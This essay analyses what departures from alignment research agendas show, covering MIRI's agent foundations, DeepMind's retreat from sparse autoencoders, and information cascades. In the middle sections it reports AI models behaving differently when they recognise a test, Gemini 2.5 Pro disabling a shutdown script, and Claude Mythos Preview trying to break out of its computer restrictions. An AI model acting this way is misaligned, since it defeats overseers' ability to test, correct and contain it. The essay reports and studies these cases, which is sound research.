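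They also disagreed about how much help alignment researchers would get. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments on existing systems, and he thought AI would greatly speed up alignment research before becoming catastrophically dangerous. What happened to MIRI's research between 2017 and 2020 can't settle either point.

### Agent foundations since 2024

MIRI itself now does very little of this work. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. The recent announcements on its website are nearly all about policy and communications.

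The former team members have not found an institution to replace MIRI. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for a grant on behalf of several of them, but AFFINE received relatively little, and the researchers had to look for money separately. Kosoy has claimed that other people followed MIRI in leaving this kind of research.

Demski was out of work for more than a month in 2024 and asked readers to support him through small monthly payments. By January 2026, he had funding for 2025 and 2026, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026). He studies when an AI system that can rewrite itself would choose to keep a property that matters for safety. He thinks the main difficulty is trust, because a system that makes itself more intelligent can't predict in detail what the new version will do.

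Demski has published two papers on this since leaving MIRI. One, written with two people he had mentored, treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are known and certain. In the other, any action has some chance of disrupting the system's own reasoning, as when a robot damages its memory by walking past a strong magnet. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

Most of his hope for 2026 rests on the work of Sam Eisenstat, a former colleague at MIRI who developed a mathematical theory of concepts called condensation. Suppose two people separately compress the records of a thousand weather stations. Each could list the rainfall at every station, but would save space by noting once that a storm had passed over, so both would end up with something like the concept of a storm. According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), the theory's central claim is that any two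 agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on what concepts it contains.

The review *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the theory to research on natural abstractions by John Wentworth, who has never worked on MIRI's team but has similar aims. If an AI system's concepts resemble ours, researchers may be able to find them inside the system and check what it is trying to do. Demski hopes the theory will also help define terms such as "agency" and "corrigibility" in a way that still makes sense after a system has changed its whole picture of the world.

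Other people have begun to take an interest. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) lists open questions and cites articles on the theory by several other writers. Duleba, who once publicly explained MIRI's turn towards communications, has left to work on alignment theory with Wentworth. But Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, which counts Eisenstat among the researchers in that area, puts the area's full-time staff at only 1 to 10. This figure is rough, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on only about two hours of work per entry.

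Agent foundations is still producing new mathematics, which counts against reading the closure of MIRI's team as a sign that the agenda was exhausted. The new work doesn't refute Soares and Yudkowsky, who doubted that the mathematics would arrive in time to make AI safe.

AI might change how long such research takes. In July 2026 Resolution, a new alignment organisation, published *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to automate much of its theoretical and experimental work, and argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory. It doesn't expect to prove that a superintelligent system is safe before anyone builds one, but it still wants principled reasons for confidence.

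Resolution is not a successor to MIRI's team, and faster AI progress also leaves less time for the research. Automation may help agent foundations less than other kinds of theory. An AI system can quickly prove a stated theorem, but much of the work in agent foundations is finding out what to state. In 2018 Soares thought that naming the problem precisely was half the work.

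## What did Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders show?

Outsiders had to take MIRI's word for why its secret research failed. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, however, it published the experiments that had disappointed it and listed the outside results that had influenced it. Outsiders can therefore judge how well those results support the decision, and whether the decision itself is further evidence.

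The team had been one of the main proponents of SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them, designed new varieties, and released a collection called Gemma Scope for other researchers to use.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Researchers once hoped that each of the model's neurons would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". There is no gain with three neurons, which form only three pairs, but 1,000 neurons can form 499,500 pairs.

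An SAE is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. Its first half converts the activations x into a much longer list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero. Its second half tries to rebuild x from the few that aren't zero, by adding up a fixed direction d for each feature:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In one common design, training reduces the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

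The first term measures how far the copy x̂ is from the original. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they name each feature after training by reading the passages in which it is most active.

Excitement about the method began in October 2023, when researchers writing in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* extracted a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model. By May 2024 they had done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both words and pictures. Crouse (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Research Reveals More About How LLMs Affect Security and Bias* that they hoped interpretability could become a "test set for safety". Such a test would show whether a model that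 seems safe in training will be safe in use. About two weeks after the Claude 3 Sonnet results, OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later described the early hopes as very ambitious. SAEs were supposed to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one cleanly, and ideally account for everything in the model's activations. An SAE could fail at the last two and still be good at finding unexpected concepts.

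### The test on harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check SAEs against, so the team looked for a practical task to test them on. In their announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller language models. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training.

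The standard tool for detecting harmful requests is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score how harmful a request is. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples. An SAE-based probe works the same way but uses the values of one or a few SAE features instead of the raw activations.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained one of four jailbreaks. It then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from different collections and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

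The team measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

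Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt. But they thought SAE-based probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The results went the other way:

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
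| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse, though the best feature sometimes came close after extra training of the SAE |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations | About 0.002 below the ordinary linear probe | About 0.05 below the ordinary linear probe |

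Extra training on conversations improved the SAEs but closed only about half the gap. The team was also surprised that the linear probe worked so well, since harmful intent seems complicated to detect. Nanda has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he is "a big convert to probes".

SAEs did help the team clean its data. The team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks was good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which presumably improved the linear probe too. The comparison therefore understates what SAEs contributed, although other researchers have found such clues by simpler methods.

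### The rest of the evidence

Smith and colleagues called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They put more weight on the fact that other groups had also got negative results using SAEs for different kinds of probing, for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and for steering its behaviour, and that most successes involved rather contrived tasks, such as recognising a certain kind of computer code. If SAEs were a great advance, the team argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for which they beat simpler methods.

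The features themselves had faults. Weak activation of a feature often seemed to mean nothing, and a feature might fail to respond to some examples of its concept. In a fault called absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for animals might respond to every animal except cats because a separate feature responds to cats.

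Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs will transform interpretability, and each negative result is 1.5 times as likely if they won't as if they will. One such result lowers her estimate to 40%. Five independent results have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and lower it to about 12%.

But the results were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), the most thorough of the parallel studies, compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. It found that the SAE-based probes had an advantage only when many of the labels were wrong or, perhaps, when examples were scarce. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, from the DeepMind team, co-wrote it. Its data were new, but it shared some of the DeepMind study's assumptions about what makes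 a fair test, so together they are somewhat weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

In the announcement, the team said it would deprioritise basic research on SAEs "for the moment" but keep them as a tool. It thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but not that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a new variety that seemed to reduce absorption, and said it might return to the research if somebody made progress on the main faults. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the probing study's first authors, similarly considered it reasonable for people with a promising idea to keep working on a more ambitious kind of SAE.

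### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubted that the main experiment tested SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly split a model's activations into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. They seem not to, at least here, which is a disappointment for interpretability in general rather than for SAEs in particular. He also thought researchers had chosen their practical tasks badly, because understanding the model was often unlikely to help with them.

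A linear probe used only to sort prompts doesn't explain anything about the model, so Marks didn't count it as interpretability. If it beats an SAE, that shows the task didn't require understanding the model. He thought some other evidence, such as SAEs' poor reconstruction of activations, did count against SAEs specifically.

Nanda replied that the probing result was only one factor in his decision, though an emotionally salient one. He said his team disagreed about how much it should count. But he maintained that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should work on practical tasks, and that detecting harmful intent is an important one. He would have been content if the SAEs had done only slightly worse. To him, the size of the gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

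Their disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose a perfect SAE would have a 70% chance of losing to the linear probe, and a bad one a 90% chance. Then a loss favours "bad" by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If a perfect SAE would have a 20% chance of losing by a wide margin and a bad one a 60% chance, a wide loss favours "bad" by a ratio of 3. Whether the margin was wide depends on how many SAE features the probe used. Single features did much worse than the linear probe, while probes with five or more features usually came close.

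The team conceded some of Marks's point in its announcement, saying that in hindsight it was much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But his objection doesn't apply to the bottom row of the table. A perfect SAE would copy the activations exactly, so a linear probe would work as well on the copy as on the original. The actual copies lost information about harmful intent, and most of the damage appeared only on unfamiliar prompts. This result is less dramatic than the others, but it is the experiment's clearest evidence against SAEs in particular.

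The two sides were closer by the end of the discussion. Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that need not be the true ones. Marks agreed and said he had always used SAEs this way. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents probably did need to change their views substantially.

He still expected interpretability to be useful where the right training data don't exist. For example, if every nurse in a collection of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier trained on it may learn to detect gender instead of profession, and no example in the collection would reveal the mistake. Marks and his colleagues had used SAE features to find and remove the parts of a classifier that depended on gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well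 too, so he became less confident that the SAE technique would succeed on harder cases.

### The pivot of December 2025

Nine months later, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had abandoned a much larger goal, completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of highly capable AI, and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", experiments on present models that resemble those problems. It would also try the simplest methods first. The team considered the objection that it was just giving up, and answered "Maybe?" It had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but it still aimed to make AI safe and thought the new approach served that aim better.

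The team turned away from SAEs partly out of disappointment. It thought it had made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 by trying to make SAEs' reconstructions more accurate without knowing how accurate they needed to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the errors showed no sign of going away. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts tend to compensate, which is called self-repair and makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did.

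The other reason was that better opportunities had appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model was running, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction. Nobody could have done the experiment a year earlier, because signs of a test rarely changed how models behaved then.

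The DeepMind team had a similar experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions came first, although its behavior had looked like self-preservation. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

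In the threshold model, disappointment lowered p, the chance that complete reverse-engineering would succeed in time, and new opportunities raised W, the value of the team's best alternative. Either change might have been enough to make the team switch. The team said its strongest argument was now that the new approach seemed to work, which is a claim about W. It couldn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, but it wanted results within about ten years and particularly valued work that would produce them within two to five. So the December decision is strong evidence that the team had found something better to do, moderate evidence that complete reverse-engineering will be too slow, and weak evidence that it is impossible.

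The disappointment extended beyond DeepMind. A few months earlier, Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, had defended it against sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). But he conceded that he couldn't point to a success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts still thought a company should make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually stop being enough.

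### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days, speaking for himself and not his team, that reports of the death of ambitious interpretability were exaggerated. He compared it to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at every step and often reveals several false assumptions at once, rather than printing out a few values and guessing. He also expected future AI systems to be very different from present ones, and argued that researchers who know why a safety technique works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

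Recent results from Gao's team supported him. In 2022 other researchers had worked out how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500 channels, and it left out other large parts of the network. Gao's team trained new models in which most of the connections were zero, and could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

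Gao's team also tested their explanations more strictly. To check that an explanation leaves out nothing important, researchers disable the rest of the model by fixing each part at its average value, then see whether the model can still do the task. The earlier researchers averaged over examples of the task, so the fixed parts could still supply some information about it. Gao's team averaged over the model's whole training data, which removes most of that information.

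These results don't show that anyone can understand a commercial model in this way. The method requires a new model, and Gao acknowledged that it can't scale to the largest ones. Every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures of understanding that he and his colleagues could think of. He hoped to produce a fully understandable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and then use what they learned to do the same for GPT-2.

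Gao and the DeepMind team agreed that researchers should test their work against evidence often, but disagreed about what to measure. DeepMind wanted to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Gao thought researchers could make steady progress on measures of how well they understood a network, as long as they replaced each measure when they discovered its flaws. If he is right, a method could perform worse than a linear probe for years while still progressing towards something no linear probe can do. One critic replied that full understanding was unattainable because no person could ever hold all the details of a large network in mind, but still wanted most of the research Gao favoured to continue.

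### What the groups that stayed have done

Anthropic's researchers knew SAEs at least as well as DeepMind's, and they continued to use them. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, they investigated its attempts to break out of the restrictions on its computer. According to Astral Codex Ten, SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. But the model became more aggressive when the researchers suppressed these features, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risky actions and hold back.

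Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour, but noted that even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, many of which concern only grammar or word choice. A group in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations over each whole turn before applying the SAE. An AI judge rated the resulting features as describing a turn more completely than ordinary ones in 77% of comparisons. But the new features were worse for picking out one turn from a set of ten, with a success rate of 74%, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

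Anthropic has also developed an alternative, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. One language model is trained to describe an activation in words well enough that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers check them by other methods, including SAE features. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that had given the wrong answer to a sum. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, 491, and SAE features for numbers ending in 91 confirmed this.

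Marks and Subhash Kantamneni are both co-authors of that paper. Kantamneni, who now works at Anthropic, was also the first author of the negative probing study. Anthropic's use of SAEs in 2026 therefore looked much like what the DeepMind team had recommended in March 2025, which was to explore a model with them without expecting a complete account of it. DeepMind hadn't stopped using them either. In January 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, announced that it had added Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's earlier collection.

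Research on the faults of SAEs has mostly supported the sceptics. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. Three of the four leading kinds of SAE accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data fairly well from the wrong features, which suggests that the DeepMind team was right to regret spending so long on reconstruction quality. Other researchers found that some standard measures of SAE quality couldn't reliably distinguish a trained model's features from those of a network with random weights.

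Some successors to SAEs try to correct particular faults. An SAE would represent a rabbit by a single direction, but a method from the interpretability company Goodfire can use several related directions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers would end up with a set of complementary tools. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for a different compromise between DeepMind's position and Gao's, in which researchers train AI assistants to understand a model fully and then answer people's questions about it.

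### A second look at neurons

In October 2026 another Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, challenged the assumption behind SAEs. He had helped develop the theory of superposition at OpenAI, and he now thought the field had misread the evidence for it. Researchers had long cited a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detected pointed shapes.

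He found similar explanations for most neurons in language models. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now thought that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, was roughly 90%. *I Can See Everything*, a review of his essay and the reactions to it, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

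Some OpenAI staff called it a major moment in scientific history, but interpretability researchers, including Gao, were reportedly much calmer. Nanda doubted that knowing most of what a neuron does could ever guarantee a complete understanding, because a neuron that looks harmless might do something different in combination with others.

If Cammarata is right, SAEs solved a problem that networks mostly don't have, and complete understanding may be easier than either DeepMind or Gao had assumed. The failure of SAEs would then be good evidence against the method but almost none against the goal of complete understanding. His own career is also a reason for caution about treating a departure as evidence. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he once left interpretability, pessimistic about its future. An outsider who lowered her estimate of the field's tractability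 when he left should have raised it again by now, though perhaps not fully, because nobody has yet shown that explanations of single neurons add up to an understanding of a whole model.

### What the decision added to the results

A reader who knew nothing about the DeepMind team could have reached most of its conclusions from its experiments and the parallel studies. These showed that SAEs did worse than a simple method on an important task, discarded relevant information, and were good at revealing surprises in data. The reader would have found it harder to judge whether the faults could be fixed. The team's pessimism about fixing all of them drew on a year of trying to build better SAEs. But the team also said that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one, so even on this point it didn't claim to know much more than its readers.

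An outsider who has read the results should therefore be careful not to count them twice. Suppose she gives SAEs a 40% chance of transforming interpretability, and the published results have a likelihood ratio of 4 against it. Her estimate falls to 14%. If she had known only that the team was leaving, she might have given its departure a ratio of 5, but most of that 5 came from the same results. Since she already knows the results, she should ask how likely such a team would be to leave after seeing them. If the answer is 80% when SAEs won't transform interpretability and 60% when they will, the ratio is 1.3, and her estimate falls only to 11%. If she used the ratio of 5 instead, it would fall to 3%.

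The team also lost fairly little by turning away from sparse autoencoders. Its members kept their jobs and had several promising projects to move to, much as a drug company with many candidates can drop one and move to another. But they had to admit publicly that much of a year's work had been badly directed, which is some reason to believe them.

For outsiders, the decision was mainly evidence about priorities. The team thought too many people were working on SAEs and that an additional researcher could do more good elsewhere. No probing experiment could have shown this, because it depends on what else researchers could work on and how many people already work on each topic. The judgment could also become false if enough researchers acted on it. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso already thought that the people telling him SAEs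 don't work had overcorrected.

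## When does following others out become an information cascade?

When ten researchers have left an agenda, some of them may have left mainly because the others did, so their departures may be weaker evidence against it than ten independent assessments would be. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier decisions and ignore their own information, so later decisions reveal nothing new.

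The theory dates from two papers that appeared within months of each other in 1992: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Banerjee's examples include academics who choose a topic because it is currently "hot". The people in these models reason correctly and care about making the right choice, not about conforming, but as a group they can still go badly wrong.

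### Why the third researcher leaves

Suppose an agenda is equally likely to be tractable or intractable, and the researchers working on it decide one after another whether to stay. Each has a private signal that is right two times in three, such as her impression from a year of experiments. She can see earlier researchers' decisions but not their signals. She stays if she thinks the agenda is probably tractable, leaves if she thinks it probably isn't, and follows her own signal if she is undecided.

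Imagine that the first two researchers have bad signals and the third has a good one.

1. The first researcher puts the probability that the agenda is tractable at 1/3, and leaves.
2. The second infers that the first had a bad signal. A good signal of her own would have cancelled it, and she would have stayed. But hers is bad too, so her estimate is 1/5, and she leaves.
3. The third infers that both had bad signals. Her own good signal cancels only one of them, so her estimate is 1/3, and she leaves as well.

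The third researcher would have left whether her signal was good or bad, so the fourth learns nothing from her exit. The fourth is then in the same position as the third was, so she also leaves regardless of her own signal, and so does everyone after her.

An outsider who sees ten exits has therefore learned about only two signals. The probability of two bad signals is 4/9 if the agenda is intractable and 1/9 if it is tractable. This likelihood ratio of 4 should lower her estimate of the probability that the agenda is tractable from 50% to 20%. If the ten had judged independently, the ratio would have been 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and her estimate would have fallen to 0.1%.

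The same reasoning can keep researchers on an agenda as easily as it can drive them away. If the first two researchers have good signals, everyone stays, including many later researchers whose own experiments are going badly. The outcome can depend on the order of the signals. With two good signals and two bad ones, everyone stays if the good ones come first and leaves if the bad ones do.

If the first two researchers disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third starts afresh. Each pair has a 5/9 chance of agreeing, so on average fewer than four researchers use their own information before a cascade begins. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the theory, give the probability that a cascade is correct, when each signal is right with probability p, as

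p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 2/3 this is 80%. So even if an agenda is tractable, there is a 20% chance that everyone eventually abandons it, and adding another thousand researchers to the line doesn't reduce that chance. By contrast, if 25 researchers decided independently, the majority would be right about 96% of the time.

In Banerjee's best-known example, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The prior probability that A is better is 51%. Ninety-nine of the people have a signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she follows the prior and chooses A. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, and they all eat at A even though B is almost certainly better.

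The second diner made the best choice she could for herself. But if she had followed her own signal, the third diner would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a "herd externality". A researcher who follows others out of an agenda similarly deprives later researchers of what she learned from her own work.

### When the founder leaves first

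In practice, a founder usually knows more than the others and may well be the first to leave. If his signal is right nine times in ten, his exit lowers everyone else's estimate from 50% to 10%. A colleague with a favorable signal raises hers only to 18%, so she leaves too, and the cascade begins after a single decision. Ten exits then have a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as the founder's exit alone.

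Colleagues would follow the founder even if his advantage were much smaller than this. If his signal is right 70% of the time, a colleague with a favorable signal puts the agenda's chances at 46% after he leaves, so she leaves too. Everyone is then relying on his exit alone, which has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If his signal were right only 65% of the time, she would use her own signal, and two exits would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Later researchers are therefore better off when the founder's signal is slightly less accurate than his colleagues' than when it is slightly more accurate.

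Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) conclude that it might be best for the least informed people to decide first, but they admit it isn't easy to see how that would come about. Well-informed people usually have less to gain from waiting to see what others do. In alignment, a founder may also be the only person whose decision anyone notices.

### Exit waves

Real researchers keep learning from their own work and can leave whenever they like, rather than deciding once at a time someone else has chosen. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) studies what happens when people in this position can also watch each other.

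Suppose ten teams are working on an agenda. If the agenda is tractable, each team has a 20% chance per year of making a breakthrough, which it keeps secret, and a team that has made one never leaves. If the agenda is intractable, no team makes a breakthrough. After two years, a researcher on a team without a breakthrough thinks there is a 40% chance that the agenda is tractable, and she will stop working on it if her estimate falls below 35%.

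Then another team leaves, which means it hasn't had a breakthrough. Not having one is 0.64 times as likely if the agenda is tractable as if it isn't, so her estimate falls to 30%. She now has a reason to leave too, as does every other team without a breakthrough. But if they were all about to leave at once, she would do better to wait a moment and count how many teams stayed, because those teams would be the ones with breakthroughs.

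In equilibrium, each unsuccessful team therefore leaves only with some probability, say 10%. If none of the other eight teams leaves, that is mildly good news about all of them, and her estimate recovers to 37%. If two leave, her estimate falls to 18%, and others will probably follow. Murto and Välimäki call such a run of departures an exit wave. It ends when nobody leaves for a moment, or when no unsuccessful team is left.

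The size of a wave of exits is partly random, and Murto and Välimäki prove that this holds however many players there are. So one agenda might lose a single team and an equally poor one might lose six in the same month.

People in this model keep learning from their own work, so information isn't permanently lost, unlike in the 1992 models. Watching others also makes them stay longer on average, because each team that hasn't left slightly encourages the rest. Staying longer helps if the agenda is good, but if it is bad, they find out too late, so a sudden wave of exits may be overdue rather than hasty.

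### The survivor's curse

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) describes a similar effect between two firms racing to make an invention, where only the winner gets the prize. Each firm begins with some private indication of how promising the project is, and after that it can see only whether its rival is still in the race.

A firm with mediocre information may continue because it assumes that its rival has a good reason to. If the rival quits, the firm discovers that the reason was weaker than it had thought. A firm that was already close to quitting then leaves at once and regrets not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. If the rival instead carries on after a firm quits, the firm that quit may realise that it left too soon, because the rival now has both firms' information.

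The remaining firm exits after combining its own information with what it learned from its rival, and finding that its own wasn't good enough to justify going on. In a cascade, it would have followed its rival regardless of its own information. An outsider who sees both exits should treat the second as some evidence, but weaker evidence than an independent judgement.

The model also provides a possible way to detect this behaviour. If all the information were public, firms with different costs and prospects would quit at different times. So if very different firms quit almost together, they were probably learning from each other's decisions. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth-generation computers" of the 1980s, which were meant to run enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued the idea, and all dropped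 it around the beginning of the 1990s. But the few machines they built had also failed commercially, which everyone could see, so the programmes may have ended more because of public news than because of the survivor's curse.

The curse should be milder among alignment researchers because they have less to hide from each other and can return to an agenda they left, which is impossible in the model. It is most likely among teams that publish little and are reassured by each other's persistence.

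### What prevents or breaks a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it rests on so little information. In the original example, the odds on the agenda are 1 to 4 whether ten researchers have left or ten thousand. If somebody then publishes an encouraging result that is only as reliable as one researcher's private signal, the odds improve to 1 to 2. The next researcher with a good signal is at even odds, so she follows her signal and stays, and later researchers can learn from decisions again.

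In a numerical example from the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each signal is right 75% of the time and 1,000 people decide in turn. Without public information, the group ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

Published reasons can prevent a cascade from starting. If every researcher who leaves describes what she found, the third researcher's good signal becomes public even though she acts against it, and enough good signals will outweigh the first two bad ones. Publishing only a probability estimate would also work. The third researcher leaves whatever her signal is, but her estimate is 33% if it is good and 11% if it is bad, so the estimate reveals her signal. A choice on a finer scale can have the same effect, because someone who can cut her time on an agenda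 by any amount reveals more about her signal than someone who must either stay or go.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that a vague public signal released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first decisions less informative. An early rumour that an agenda is in trouble might have this effect.

A very well-informed person can break a cascade too. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved that people eventually settle on the right choice if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) explains that there is then always some chance that the next person knows enough to do the opposite, however many people have made the same decision. Suppose a researcher whose signal is right nine times in ten arrives after the ten exits and her signal is good. She puts the agenda's chances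 at 69% and stays. If the next researcher knows how good her judgement is, he stays even if his own signal is bad, because he still thinks the agenda has a 53% chance. A cascade of staying has then replaced the cascade of exits, but it is also fragile.

Finally, some people can decide independently. Banerjee shows that in a large enough group, a rule that stops the first few people from seeing each other's choices can make everyone better off in expectation. In the example, if five researchers decided separately and all left, the likelihood ratio would be 32 instead of 4. Even without a rule, people who trust their own signals more than they should can help others in the same way, because their choices reveal those signals.

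### How people behave in the laboratory

Economists have tested how often people trust their own signals too much. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt designed the standard experiment in 1997. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. The ball indicated the right urn two times in three. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses gave people reason to ignore their own ball.

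Later experiments found more resistance to following others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 of them. When participants would have done better to contradict their own signal and follow others, they usually didn't. On average, they contradicted their signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas a rational person needs only slightly more than even odds.

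Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias in their comment on this work, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the participants knew the true figures. Using the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, the comment found that participants made the better choice in 60% of the cases where they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Where participants should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time. They tended to abandon it once the probability that it was wrong passed 61%. Their mistakes cost them fairly little, as they earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought them when they should have followed others.

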